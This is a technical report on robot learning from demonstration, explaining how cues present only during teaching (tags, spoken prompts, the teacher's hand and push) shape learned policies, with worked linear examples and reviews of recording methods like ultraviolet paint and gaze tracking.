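# Teaching robots with cues that are absent at deployment: the gap between guided and unguided observations

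## What the robot's sensors record during teaching and during autonomous work

In learning from demonstration, or imitation learning, a person teaches a robot a skill by example instead of programming each movement. The person takes the robot through the task repeatedly while its cameras and joint sensors record. A learning algorithm then fits a function to the recordings, and that function later controls the robot without the person's help. The approach suits skills that people can perform but cannot easily write down. *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup. Companies now collect such recordings on a large scale. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality*, by the Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team (2026), reports about 207,000 hours of them in the team's own records.

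During a demonstration, the robot's sensors record some of what the teacher adds to the scene, such as a printed tag on an object, a spoken explanation, or a hand across the camera's view. In this report, a cue is anything the teacher adds during a demonstration, on purpose or not, that the robot will lack when it works alone. The robot learns from guided observations, which its sensors record while a cue is present, but it has to act on unguided observations, which they record when it works alone.

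### From camera image to arm movement

In *CIVIL*, Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025) asked ten people to teach a robot arm to pick up a cup and put it under a coffee machine. One camera filmed the whole table and a second was mounted at the end of the arm. The cup always started in the same spot, the machine's position varied along the table's edge, and a coffee pod, a sugar box and a jar of coffee were placed at random.

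At every time step the robot stores an observation and an action. The observation is the current sensor data, which consists of two camera images, the angles of the arm's seven joints, and whether the gripper is open. The action is what the arm does next, given as seven joint velocities and a command to open or close the gripper. A policy is a function from observations to actions, and training adjusts this function until its outputs match the recorded actions.

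Each image in this experiment has 200 by 200 pixels with three color values per pixel, or 120,000 numbers, and very few of them matter for the task. Most policies therefore contain an encoder, a part of the network that turns the image into a much shorter list of numbers called features. The rest of the policy works from these features. Good features for the coffee task would encode the position and orientation of the cup and the location of the machine, but not the sugar box. In ordinary training, nobody specifies the features, and the encoder learns to extract whatever helps reproduce the teacher's actions.

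The simplest training method is behavior cloning, which treats the recordings as an ordinary supervised learning problem with observations as inputs and the teacher's actions as the correct answers. Ablett, Limoyo and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal and Force-Matched Imitation Learning with a See-Through Visuotactile Sensor*, use the standard loss:

L(π) = Σ (π(o) − a)², summed over all pairs (o, a) in the demonstrations

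Here π is the policy, o is an observation and a is the action the teacher showed. The loss depends only on the distance between the policy's action and the teacher's, not on whether the cup ends up under the machine or why the teacher reached where they did. Policies that output probabilities use a different formula, which rewards a high probability for the teacher's action, but the principle is the same.

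### Demonstrating by remote control and by hand

In teleoperation, the teacher controls the robot through a joystick, a headset or a second arm. *Ark* (2025), a paper on an open-source software framework for robot learning, notes that this lets the teacher stay at a safe distance, but that doing it well tends to take a skilled operator, because the teacher often has a poor view of the scene and has to translate hand movements into the controls of an unfamiliar machine.

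In kinesthetic teaching, the teacher takes hold of the arm and moves it through the task. According to *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), the system records the joint states, the position and orientation of the end of the arm, and the gripper commands. (The survey classifies kinesthetic teaching as teleoperation, but most of the literature separates the two.) Ablett and colleagues set the arm's stiffness and damping close to zero so that the teacher can move it by hand. They name two advantages of kinesthetic teaching: the teacher can feel through the arm when the robot touches something, and the method needs no equipment beyond the arm.

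The choice of teaching method affects which cues end up in the data. In kinesthetic teaching, the teacher's body is in the scene and the teacher's muscles help produce the movement. Teleoperation mostly avoids both, but tags and speech can still end up in the data. The ten people in the coffee study used a joystick, and their recordings contained markers and spoken prompts.

### The cues, and why each one goes away

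Suppose a teacher sticks a marker on the cup, says "pick up the coffee cup", takes hold of the robot's arm and guides it to the machine. That demonstration contains at least four cues the robot will not have when it works on its own.

The markers in Dai and colleagues' experiments were 3D-printed cubes 20 millimeters wide, with a machine-readable pattern on five faces and a reusable adhesive on the sixth. Software uses the pattern to compute where the marked object is. Participants needed less than 15 seconds to attach their markers, which is little effort for a dozen demonstrations. Using markers permanently for a task like making coffee would be impractical, because somebody would have to tag every cup that enters the kitchen, keep the tag facing the camera and stick it back on after washing. The camera also failed to detect the markers in some frames, even in the researchers' own demonstrations.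 The teacher therefore removes the markers after the demonstrations.

The spoken prompt names what matters at a given moment, such as the cup or an indicator light on the machine. A microphone records it and speech recognition turns it into text. Providing these prompts at deployment would require a person to stand beside the robot and comment on its work, which would save little labor compared with making the coffee by hand. An instruction that the user will still give at deployment is part of the robot's regular input, not a cue. Vision-language-action models, the large pretrained networks that map images and an instruction to robot actions, normally receive a request both in training and in use. FiLM, one of the methods that Dai and colleagues compared with their own, also requires language prompts in both phases, so the same sentence would not count as a cue for a robot running FiLM.

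The teacher's hand is absent during autonomous work because the robot is being taught to work without it. *DexForce* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) teaches a robot hand by moving its fingers. Images of such a demonstration would contain the operator's hand, while images at test time contain only the robot, so *DexForce* does not train on the original footage. *KineDex* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) and *HALO* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) report the same mismatch. The teacher's hand also covers part of the scene, often the object that the robot is about to grasp. Ablett and colleagues mention that even a shadow is enough to cause a mismatch when the teacher is out of the frame.

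The push is harder to picture, since what goes missing is a force. When a robot finger rests on a hard surface, pressing harder does not move it. Chen and colleagues show that the recorded fingertip position is therefore the same whether the operator presses lightly or firmly. During autonomous work a controller has to produce the force, and theirs behaves like a damped spring:

F = k(x_target − x_current) − d·v

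where k is the stiffness, d the damping and v the speed of the fingertip. If the target is the recorded position, the spring goes slack just as the finger reaches the surface, and the robot touches without pressing. In the coffee example, fingers that close to exactly the recorded width touch the cup and do not hold it. Across six tasks, among them unscrewing a nut and flipping a box, policies that learned from the bare positions had success rates near zero. Policies that learned from targets corrected for the measured force averaged 76%. Both groups received force readings among their inputs, so the difference lies in the actions they learned to copy.

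During teaching, a force sensor at the robot's wrist measures the force of the object against the robot together with the force of the teacher's hand. Ablett and colleagues explain that the two cannot be separated from the wrist reading alone. When the robot works by itself, the sensor measures only the force from the object, so adding a force sensor does not automatically make the two sets of readings comparable.

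Markers and spoken prompts are deliberate cues that the teacher adds because they carry information about the task, and the engineer has to keep that information after the cues are gone. Hands and shadows are accidental traces, and ideally the policy's actions do not change with them. The push is a mixed case. The teacher applies it on purpose because the task needs force, but the wrist sensor also unintentionally measures the effect of the teacher's arm. The engineer has to keep the contact force and discard the rest.

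### The gap in symbols

Let s stand for the scene, meaning the robot, the objects and the lighting, and c for the cue. The sensors turn the two together into an observation, o(s, c). Without a cue they deliver o(s, ∅). Let a*(s) be the right action in scene s. Two average errors then describe a policy π:

- guided error: the average of (π(o(s, c)) − a*(s))² over the scenes and cues in the demonstrations
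- unguided error: the average of (π(o(s, ∅)) − a*(s))² over the same scenes with no cue

Behavior cloning lowers the guided error, but the unguided error measures how well the robot performs in autonomous work. The scenes are the same in both lines, and only the robot's observations of them differ. The task is also the same because a* depends only on s, as a cup with a sticker on it needs the same grasp as a cup without one.

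If every demonstration contains the cue, nothing in the training data ties the policy's output on o(s, ∅), the observation without the cue, to the right action. The output there is a by-product of fitting images that contain the cue, and more demonstrations of the same kind do not help. Measuring error on held-out demonstrations, the usual check, does not reveal the problem because those demonstrations contain the cue too. The effect on performance can still be small, depending on how much the network's features change when the cue is removed.

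A marker or a hand in view changes only the robot's observations, and the recorded action is still a good one for the robot working alone. A push also makes the recorded position the wrong command, so an engineer has to correct the action labels as well as the observations.

### Drift and broken correlations

Behavior cloning has an older and better-known weakness that produces similar-looking failures. If the policy steers the gripper one centimeter too far to the left, the next image shows the gripper in a position that never occurred during teaching. The policy's next action is then a little worse, and the arm drifts further from anything in the demonstrations. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, traced the problem to the learned policy's influence on its own future inputs and derived a bound on the resulting loss that grows with the square of the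 task's length. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) introduced the standard remedy, DAgger, which runs the learned policy, has the expert supply the correct actions for the situations it reaches, adds these to the data and trains the policy again.

Theorists are still working out how bad the drift can get. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) describes problems in which a policy's error when it runs by itself is exponentially larger than its error on the expert's own path. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) gives a case in which the error can grow as 2 to the power of the number of steps.

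Drift builds up as the robot acts, but a missing cue is already absent in the first frame of an autonomous run, when the robot has made no errors and the situation is otherwise as familiar as the start of any demonstration. Even a policy that made no errors would face this problem. The remedies for drift and missing cues overlap somewhat. DAgger collects unguided observations while the robot runs by itself, so it should narrow the cue gap too, provided that the teacher makes corrections without entering the camera's view.

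Another problem arises when a correlation in the demonstrations breaks during autonomous work. Dai and colleagues describe a bowl that stands next to the cup in every demonstration. If the bowl is always, say, 20 centimeters to the left of the cup, then "go to the cup" and "go 20 centimeters to the right of the bowl" fit the recordings equally well, and more demonstrations with the same arrangement cannot show which is correct. They express this algebraically for a linear policy. If W* is the correct weight matrix and V is any matrix that gives zero when multiplied with the training inputs, then W* + V reproduces every demonstrated action exactly. As long as the bowl keeps its place, V contributes nothing and the robot works. Once somebody moves the bowl, V contributes an error and the arm reaches for the wrong spot.

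Researchers call this causal confusion, which means learning to act on something that merely accompanied the right action. A cue can also cause it. But the bowl is part of the scene s and may well be in its old place at deployment, where it does no harm, whereas a cue will be absent on every run. A teacher can also break the link with the bowl by moving it between demonstrations, but a teacher who guides the arm by hand cannot break the link with the hand by leaving it out of half of them.

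Recordings can also contain too little. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied how long a robot should act before using a new observation. They found that drift affects the answer, but less than the demonstrators' reliance on memory and other information outside the policy's observations. The Maniformer team measured the effect of such information by placing a block outside the robot's initial field of view and having operators pick it up with the nearer of the robot's two hands. When the operators stood in the room, saw the block and reached for it, the resulting policy chose the correct arm in 50% of 30 trials, no better than chance. Restricting the operators to the robot's own view did not help while they still knew in advance where the block was (53%). When they made the robot lean over and look before they chose an arm, the policy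 chose correctly every time, although it completed the whole pick-and-place task in only 60% of trials. Removing markers or hands from the images would not have helped the policies that scored about 50%, because the block was missing from their training images and from the robot's first view when it worked alone.

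## How a cue that will disappear changes what the policy learns

The demonstrations contain no information that the marker on the cup will be missing at deployment. If the marker's position predicts the teacher's action, training can put weight on it as on any other input, and the size of that weight determines how badly the robot performs without the marker. For a linear policy, a few lines of algebra give the exact effect of removing the marker. Neural networks behave similarly in some respects and worse in others.

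### Many sets of weights fit the same demonstrations

When the bowl is always next to the cup, a linear policy with the wrong weights, W* + V, can fit the demonstrations as well as one with the correct weights, W*. Dai and colleagues collect the joint angles and pixel values in a matrix Z with one row per time step. The two policies fit equally well when Z V = 0, because then Z (W* + V) = Z W*. The matrices V that satisfy this condition make up the null space of Z. If no column of Z is a linear combination of the others, the null space contains only zero, and W* is the only solution. Here, the columns that describe the bowl are linear combinations of those that describe the cup, so the null space contains infinitely many other matrices.

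Only an exact dependence between inputs produces such a null space, although Dai and colleagues write that any correlation does. If the bowl's distance from the cup varies by a few millimeters, W* is again the only exact solution, but the data determine it poorly, and small mistakes by the teacher can change the weights a lot. This distinction hardly matters with images, because there are far more pixels than time steps. A dozen demonstrations of 200 steps each give 2,400 rows, while one camera image of 200 by 200 pixels gives 120,000 columns. That leaves at least 117,600 independent directions in which the weights can change without affecting the fit.

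*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) had a real robot pull a book from a shelf, either horizontally or vertically depending on whether another book lay on top. In the demonstrations, a white background tended to go with the horizontal pull. When tested in front of the white background, the robot often pulled horizontally even with a book on top, causing the top book to fall, and it succeeded in 44% of trials. Success rose to 84% after the researchers identified the demonstrations responsible and rebalanced the data. In simulation, *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) found that success collapsed across models when a different object stood where the target usually was, because the robots often reached for the familiar position.

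Rebalancing only works if some demonstrations break the correlation, and a cue that is present in every demonstration leaves nothing to rebalance.

### A marker that repeats what the camera shows

Take a policy with two inputs. The cup stands at a distance s from the middle of the table, to the left or right, and the right action is to move by s. The camera supplies s. The marker supplies k times s, where k depends, for example, on the unit in which the marker software reports positions. With weights w₁ and w₂ the robot moves by

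w₁ · s + w₂ · ks = (w₁ + k w₂) s

Every pair of weights with w₁ + k w₂ = 1 fits the demonstrations perfectly. These pairs have the form (1 + tk, −t), where the number t corresponds to V. When the marker is gone, its input is zero and the robot moves by (1 + tk) s. This movement is correct if t = 0, but the robot doesn't move at all if t = −1/k, and it overshoots if t is positive.

The training method therefore makes the choice. Minimum-norm least squares picks the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, which is also where gradient descent ends up if both weights start at zero. It gives

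w₁ = 1/(1 + k²) and w₂ = k/(1 + k²)

Without the marker, the robot moves only 1/(1 + k²) of the distance it should, even though the camera has supplied the correct position throughout. If the cup is 10 centimeters from the middle, the robot moves 5 centimeters at k = 1 and 1 centimeter at k = 3.

This happens because gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its input, so at k = 3 the marker's weight grows three times as fast as the camera's. Both updates are also proportional to the remaining error, so they stop once the two inputs together have removed it. By then, the camera's weight has only reached 0.1.

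Robot policies with real image encoders show a related effect. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?*, compared policies that received only camera images with policies that also received the gripper's position, orientation and opening. The extra readings made the policies 15.8% worse. To find out when this happened, they ran the image-only policy on a simulated assembly task and substituted the other policy's actions for ten time steps. The substitution made little difference while the arm was moving steadily, but it reduced performance when the arm had to locate the next part.

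Their explanation is that closing the gripper changes only a few pixels but moves the gripper-opening reading from one to zero. Training can reduce the loss fastest through the gripper readings, and the image encoder then receives too little gradient to learn where the objects are. *Policy-Induced Hand Priors in Humanoid Dual-Arm Manipulation* (2026) lists several other studies in which compact readings of the robot's own state led policies to underuse vision. Those readings remain available at deployment, so they are not cues. But a marker also supplies a few clean numbers alongside 120,000 pixel values, so a policy that receives those numbers as input will probably favor them too.

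### A marker that is more accurate than the camera

In the example so far, a policy that used only the camera would have fitted the demonstrations just as well, but this changes when the marker is more accurate than the camera. Suppose s has a variance of 1, the camera supplies s plus noise with a variance of 0.25, and the marker supplies s exactly. The only best solution then puts all the weight on the marker and none on the camera. Its guided error is zero. Without the marker, the robot does not move, and its average squared error is 1, the variance of s.

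A policy trained without the marker would put a weight of 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8 on the camera. Its error would be 0.2² · 1 + 0.8² · 0.25 = 0.2, a fifth of the error of the policy trained with the marker.

Real markers are not exact, and some noise in the marker softens the result. The best weights are then proportional to the precision of each input, meaning one divided by the variance of its noise:

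| Variance of the marker's noise | Weight on camera | Weight on marker | Guided error | Unguided error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (exact) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.93 |
| 0.25 (same as camera) | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.36 |
| no marker in training | 0.8 | none | none | 0.2 |

Even a marker no better than the camera raises the unguided error from 0.2 to 0.36. Among the policies trained with a marker, the one with the lowest guided error has the highest unguided error, so an engineer who chooses by error on held-out demonstrations will choose the worst one for deployment. More demonstrations of the same kind only bring the weights closer to the values in the table.

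### Causal confusion since 2019

De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, described this combination of a better fit and worse control and named it "causal confusion", although the text mostly uses "causal misidentification". Their opening example is a car that learns to drive from camera images. One version of the policy sees a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes, and the other gets the same images with the dashboard covered. Both fit the demonstrations well, but only the second drives well on the road, because the first has learned to brake when the light is on. Since braking is what turns the light on, during autonomous driving the light stays off until the car brakes, and the car does not brake while the light is off.

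The paper tests the idea by adding the previous action to the policy's input in standard control tasks. In Atari games, the action is drawn as a small number on the screen. Policies with this input either needed many more demonstrations to reach the same score as policies without it or never reached that score. In Pong, they had a lower error on held-out demonstrations but played worse. The paper also cites earlier results by Wang and colleagues on simulated driving, where a policy with access to the car's past trajectory predicted the demonstrations better than one without it, but covered about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions.

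Their remedy was to search for the right inputs. They trained one network to work with any of the 2ⁿ subsets of n input factors, then tried different subsets in the environment or asked an expert about situations where different subsets led to different actions. A few tens of trial runs were enough on two simple control tasks. This search is unnecessary for a cue that the teacher adds on purpose, because the teacher already knows which input will disappear. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) used similar knowledge. It dealt only with policies that learn to repeat their previous action, and knowing in advance that the previous action was the problem allowed a simpler method that needed no trial runs during training.

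Researchers disagree on whether causal confusion is a separate problem. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) mentions a 2021 paper by Spencer and colleagues that attributes the failures to feedback, which also causes drift. Feedback is a reasonable alternative explanation for the brake light example, but it does not explain failures when a marker is missing from the first step.

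Guo and colleagues call the whole family "a standing hazard of imitation learning", and one of their experiments shows that a single added input can be enough to cause trouble. They added a small correction module to a large pretrained policy and trained it on the moments when a human operator took over. In a simulated task, placing a soft pad on a target, the pretrained policy succeeded 57.5% of the time and the corrected one 95%. When the module also received the action that the pretrained policy was about to take, success fell to 40%. The module's training target was the operator's action minus the pretrained policy's action. With the pretrained policy's action as an input, the module could cancel out that term, which left it to learn the operator's whole action. That was too much for a small network with little data. The added input did harm even though it was accurate and remained available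 at deployment.

### What the scene still shows when the cue is gone

How much the robot can recover depends on what the cue added to the sensor data. There are three cases, which need different remedies.

If the cue repeats what the camera already shows, the robot can do just as well without it. The marker on a cup in plain view and the two-input policy without noise are both examples. To teach the policy to act without the marker, it is enough to keep the marker out of its inputs, including the images, or to add some observations without it. In the linear example, one such observation is enough, because if the robot should move by s when the marker input is zero, then w₁ has to be 1 and w₂ has to be 0.

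A cue may also show the same thing as the camera, but more precisely. In that case, keeping the marker out of the inputs lowers the unguided error from 1 to 0.2, but no further. Whether the remaining error can shrink depends on where the camera's noise comes from. If the image shows the cup clearly but the encoder extracts its position badly, the marker's readings can serve as training targets for the encoder. Reducing the noise variance from 0.25 to 0.05 would lower the error from 0.2 to about 0.05. If the cup is blurred or half hidden, no training method can restore the missing detail, and the robot needs a better view.

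Finally, a cue can carry information that is absent from the scene. *LA4VLA* (Lin, Du and colleagues, 2026) includes three real tasks of this type: pressing one of four buttons, putting a book in one of three shelf positions, and placing a drink in one of nine grid cells. In each task, the starting scene was the same for every target, and only the instruction identified the right one. The robot also received the instruction at deployment. If the teacher had given it only during the demonstrations, even a perfect policy would have chosen the right button at most a quarter of the time, assuming equally frequent targets. Training with a squared error makes this worse. If one button is 10 centimeters to the left and another is 10 centimeters to the right, the policy with the smallest average error aims for the middle and presses neither.

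In this last case the right action depends on more than the scene, so the earlier definition of the unguided error, which compares the policy with a*(s), does not apply as it stands. Editing the images or training the encoder differently cannot help. The robot must get the missing information from another source, such as an instruction from the user, another sensor, or a separate model that works out the target. The block outside the robot's first view was a milder example, because the robot could get the missing information by leaning over and looking.

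The same cue can fall under all three cases in one kitchen. When a cup is on the table in front of the robot, a radio beacon on the cup repeats what the camera shows. The beacon is more precise than the camera when the coffee machine covers half the cup, and it is the only source of the cup's position when the cup is in a closed cupboard.

### Cues that the policy ignores

Policies can also make the opposite mistake and learn nothing from a cue. *APT* (Xu, Zhu et al., 2026) analyzes this problem for the instructions given to vision-language-action models. Those instructions remain available at deployment, but the same reasoning applies to a prompt that the teacher gives only during demonstrations.

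Let v be the image, ℓ the instruction and a the action. The entropy H(ℓ | v) measures how uncertain the instruction still is for someone who has seen the image. The conditional mutual information I(a; ℓ | v) measures how much the instruction helps to predict the action once the image is known. The two are connected by

I(a; ℓ | v) = H(ℓ | v) − H(ℓ | v, a) ≤ H(ℓ | v) ≤ ε

The first inequality holds because the entropy of the instructions is never negative. The second is an assumption that the image nearly determines the instruction in the data. In Xu and colleagues' example, if a drawer is visible, the instruction is very likely to be about opening or closing it. A policy that doesn't use the instruction can therefore come within ε of the loss of the best policy that does.

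Suppose there are two possible instructions and the image makes one of them 99% likely. H(ℓ | v) is then 0.08 bits, compared with 1 bit if the image gave no indication of which instruction to expect. In the coffee task, a teacher who says "pick up the coffee cup" at the same point in every demonstration gives the policy no information it could not infer from the images and the position of the arm.

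The bound concerns the best achievable losses and does not show which policy training will find. Xu and colleagues argue that gradient descent favors the image-only solution because it is simpler. They state the assumption about ε without measuring it, but their test results fit the argument. On LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with familiar tasks, the model π₀ succeeded 94.2% of the time. On LIBERO-PRO, which either swaps the positions of objects or names a different object in the same scene, it scored zero on every set of tasks. A newer model, π₀.₅, dropped from 96.9% to an average of 11%. Xu and colleagues' own method, which first trains the part of the network that produces actions on images alone and adds the instruction afterwards, averaged 27%.

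*Exploratory Midtraining for Robot Policies* (2026) examined attention in a policy that packs groceries. In a version trained on standard demonstrations, attention from the words naming the item was spread over the image or fell on something else. When the instruction named the soap, the robot packed the gum. Further training during operation did not fix this.

Lin and colleagues directly tested how much a policy relies on the image and how much on the instruction. They trained it on short movements with instructions such as "move upward to approach the target". Then they changed the image while keeping the instruction and the robot's state fixed, in 100 cases per condition. The movement ended on the correct side in 98% of cases with the original image, 63% with no image, and 66% with another image from the same scene. When the image came from a movement in the opposite direction, only 35%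 of the movements went the way the instruction said. Random choice would give 50%, with a standard error of 5 points for 100 cases, so the opposing image made the arm more likely to move the wrong way.

By contrast, Lin and colleagues first trained a policy on instructions and movements with the images hidden. When tested without images, 99% of its movements went in the correct direction, and 95% did when the robot's state came from an opposite movement. Once the policy had images again, this pretraining raised average success on the tasks with the buttons, books and drinks from 38.3% to 81.7%, in 20 trials per task. Pretraining on the same movements with images raised it to only 48.3%.

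The marker in the noise-free example also satisfies the bound, with ε equal to zero, because the camera image determines its reading. Yet at k = 3 the marker accounted for nine tenths of the robot's movement, while the instructions in these studies had almost no influence. A cue that adds no information can therefore receive most of the weight or almost none, depending on which input training can use more easily. A marker reading changes with every movement of the cup and relates simply to the action, while an instruction stays the same for hundreds of images. Removing a cue that the policy ignores does the robot no harm, but the teacher's effort in providing it was wasted.

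### An unfamiliar image can disturb every feature

In a linear policy, removing the marker takes away its contribution without changing the camera's. In a deep network, removing the marker may also change the camera's contribution, because the network's features depend on the whole image.

A single artificial neuron is enough to show the difference. Let s lie between 0 and 1, and let c be 1 when there is a marker in the image and 0 otherwise. The neuron computes

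h = max(0, s + c − 1)

In every demonstration c is 1, so h equals s, and the rest of the network receives the cup's exact position. Without the marker, h is max(0, s − 1), which is zero for every cup position. The policy therefore loses the position completely when the marker disappears, even though the marker's presence carried no information about where the cup was. In a linear policy, the marker's absence would only have shifted the action by a constant. The same loss can occur when accidental traces such as the teacher's hand disappear, whether or not they help to predict the action.

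A policy may fit itself too closely to its training scenes even when it uses a large encoder pretrained on many kinds of images. In *When Pre-trained Visual Representations Fall Short*, Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2025) tested 14 such encoders on ten simulated manipulation tasks, leaving the encoders unchanged and training only a small policy on top. Many such policies use one global summary of the image, which includes details such as the texture of the tabletop. They argue that the policy then fits itself to the particular background, so a small change in the scene alters its actions and the errors add up over the run. Changes that matter can also be almost invisible in the features. When the gripper stops to grasp a box, only the fingers move, so the features of those frames are nearly identical even though the actions differ.

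*TACTIC* (2026), a study of robots that combine vision with touch, tested its policies under flashing disco lights and with extra objects on the table. It suggests that many of the failures occurred because the image encoder could not produce meaningful features under these conditions. Disco lights are a much bigger change than a missing 20-millimeter cube, so the study shows an extreme case of this mechanism and provides little evidence about how strongly a missing marker would trigger it.

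This makes removal experiments harder to interpret. When Lin and colleagues blanked out the image, the policy lost the information in it but also received an input unlike anything in its training data, and the fall from 98% to 63% may reflect both. The image from the opposite movement was an ordinary one, so the 35% is better evidence that the policy was following the picture. Similarly, a robot that fails after the marker is removed was not necessarily using the marker's position.

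The remedies differ too. Tsagkas and colleagues added a small trainable layer that weights each patch of the image, so the policy can use the patches that matter for the task and discount the background. Under changed lighting and textures, this layer worked better than the usual ways of summarizing the image, and it required no new demonstrations or retraining of the encoder. By itself, it would not keep the policy from relying on a marker on the cup, because the marker sits in the patches the policy needs.

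## Recording demonstrations so that the teacher leaves little trace

A policy cannot learn to depend on a cue that is absent from its training data, so the simplest time to deal with cues is before recording starts. The teacher can still choose how to point out the important objects, where to put the cameras, and whether to move the robot by hand or steer it from a distance. The main drawbacks are that these choices can make recording take longer and make the task harder for the teacher to perform well.

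### Cue sensors and the robot's camera

The table compares five ways to point out an object such as the cup by what they add to the robot's camera image.

| Cue sensor | Trace in the robot's image | Information gained | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed tag | A patterned cube on the object | Position and orientation | Pattern must face the camera |
| Radio beacon | None if hidden, otherwise a small circuit board | Position or distance | Noisy readings |
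| Gaze tracker in a headset | None | The point in the image where the teacher is looking | Teacher must steer the robot through the headset |
| Speech | None | The name of the object | No position |
| Ultraviolet paint | Almost none in room light | The object's outline or key points | Needs a second picture under ultraviolet light |

Dai and colleagues used printed cubes with ArUco tags, a common type of marker. The robot's own camera read the tags, so they had to appear in the recorded images, and the researchers edited them out afterwards. The researchers used the tag positions only with the fixed camera, because the marked objects moved in and out of view of the camera on the arm.

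The same laboratory had earlier worked with ultra-wideband beacons, which use the radio technology in Apple's AirTags. *RECON* (Ramirez Sanchez, Nemlekar and colleagues, 2024) used the beacon readings only as training targets. A beacon works even when something covers it, so a teacher can hide it under a plate or behind a cup. In an experiment where a robot arm had to drop a piece of toast on a plate, placing a beacon near the plate took the teacher 2.3 seconds, compared with 16.6 seconds for one demonstration. A beacon in plain view would be as much of a visual cue as a printed tag, so its advantage over the tag depends on hiding it. In a simulated task, moderately noisy readings still helped the robot, but very noisy ones made it perform worse than a robot trained without beacons.

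Gaze trackers add nothing to the scene. In *Look, Focus, Act* (2025), the teacher steers the robot through a virtual-reality headset with built-in eye trackers. The headset displays the robot's camera images and sends back the image coordinates where each eye is looking. Because transmission takes time, a gaze reading could be matched to a later image, so the software numbers every image and attaches that number to the reading. If an image has no reading, the software interpolates one from the readings for neighboring images. According to *Where Do Humans Look When Demonstrating to Robots?* (2025), researchers had not previously used the common demonstration devices, such as headsets, hand-held grippers and leader arms, to record gaze.

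Speech also leaves the images unchanged. Because a word does not give an object's position, Dai and colleagues use a vision model called DEVA to find the named object in each image and draw a box around it. But speech can point out things that no tag measures, such as the color of the indicator light.

### Paint that shows only under ultraviolet light

An early example of nearly invisible marking comes from computer vision. To label training images without human labor, Thananjeyan, Kerr and colleagues (2022), in *All You Need is LUV*, coated charging cables, surgical needles and the corners of towels with transparent fluorescent paint. A camera photographed each scene in ordinary light and again under ultraviolet lamps, which made the paint glow. Software picked out the glowing pixels by color. Since nothing moved between the two pictures, those pixels also marked the object in the ordinary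 picture, which became the training input. Labeling a cable image this way took 0.178 seconds, compared with 446 seconds for a person. The equipment cost $282.

The water-based paint leaves a faint milky film on dark surfaces, and the green lacquer leaves a faint white powder. Some white papers and cloths glow blue without any paint, and nearly black materials glow only weakly.

A network might detect a film of paint that people overlook, so the best check is to test it on unpainted objects. Thananjeyan and colleagues compared outlines by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover, which gives 1 for identical outlines. On unpainted cables, the network's outlines scored 0.755 against hand-drawn ones. The outlines obtained from the paint, which were used to train the network, scored 0.787. For needles, the corresponding scores were 0.666 and 0.683. These small differences suggest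 the networks did not need the paint, although the cable scores come from only ten images each.

Taking two pictures works for a towel lying on a table, but not during a demonstration, when the arm and the objects move. *Textureless Deformable Surface Reconstruction with Invisible Markers* (2023) synchronizes the ultraviolet light with the camera shutters, so that the cameras alternately capture images with and without visible markers. *SurgPose* (2025) uses ultraviolet-reactive paint on robotic surgical tools and includes a check that the marks do not show in ordinary camera images. *Unveiling the Potential of iMarkers* (2025) hides a tag's pattern from the naked eye but keeps it readable with polarizing filters or an ultraviolet camera. With either technique, one camera could read the marks while another records nearly clean images for the policy.

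### Keeping the hand out of the frame

Even an invisible marker does not keep the teacher's body out of the images, and moving the camera often does not either. Zhang and colleagues filmed from in front of the workspace, Chen and colleagues from the robot's wrist, and Yang and colleagues from its head and both wrists, but all three groups had to deal with the teacher's hands in the images. The Zhang and Yang groups edit the hands out.

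A camera very close to the contact does better, provided that the teacher and the robot use the same arrangement. *Contact Imitation Interface* (2026) puts modules with the same contact surface and camera placement on human and robot fingertips. Images from the teacher's thumb therefore show the contact from nominally the same viewpoint as images from the robot's thumb, and the policy can train on them unchanged. But software has to reproject the images from the four cameras that record wider views of the scene, so that they match the robot's motion.

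Hand-held grippers apply the same principle. Li, Cui and Sadigh (2025) explain in *How to Train Your Robots?* that the teacher carries a robot gripper, and that the view from a camera in the hand stays similar when the robot takes over. But a camera so close to the gripper may miss the rest of the scene, such as the coffee machine while the robot is grasping the cup.

Some tasks do not need vision. In an example from *Ark*, a person guides the arm by hand while a camera films, but the policy does not use the video.

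### Why teachers still take hold of the robot

Teleoperation keeps the teacher's hands out of all the images, and most existing manipulation datasets come from it. For tasks that need a sense of touch, however, many of the demonstrations fail. Zhang and colleagues compared hand guiding with a virtual-reality system on the same model of robot hand, with 20 attempts per task:

| Task | Successful demonstrations by hand | By teleoperation |
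|---|---|---|
| Picking up a water bottle | 20 | 19 |
| Picking up a paper cup | 20 | 9 |
| Twisting off a cap | 20 | 7 |
| Plugging in a charger | 18 | 0 |
| Pressing a syringe | 20 | 4 |
| Total out of 100 | 98 | 39 |

Working through a headset, the operator could not feel the paper cup and frequently crushed it. The remote camera view made fine work, such as pressing the syringe, even more difficult. Hand guiding was also faster than teleoperation, taking about half as long for a syringe demonstration and less than a third as long for a bottle demonstration.

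Yang and colleagues found a similar advantage for mobile robots. Their system, HALO, has two arms on a cart, and the teacher holds the arms and walks. They compared it with Mobile ALOHA, in which the teacher moves a second pair of arms and the robot's arms copy the motion. Collecting a demonstration with HALO was 2.9 times faster for pushing a chair under a table and 2.8 times faster for taking apart a Lego structure. With Mobile ALOHA, the operator often succeeded with the chair but had to pause before grasping it, because the base restricted the operator's movement. One person, who had not used any of the systems before, made all the recordings. Prior practice therefore did not favor any system, but other operators might get different results.

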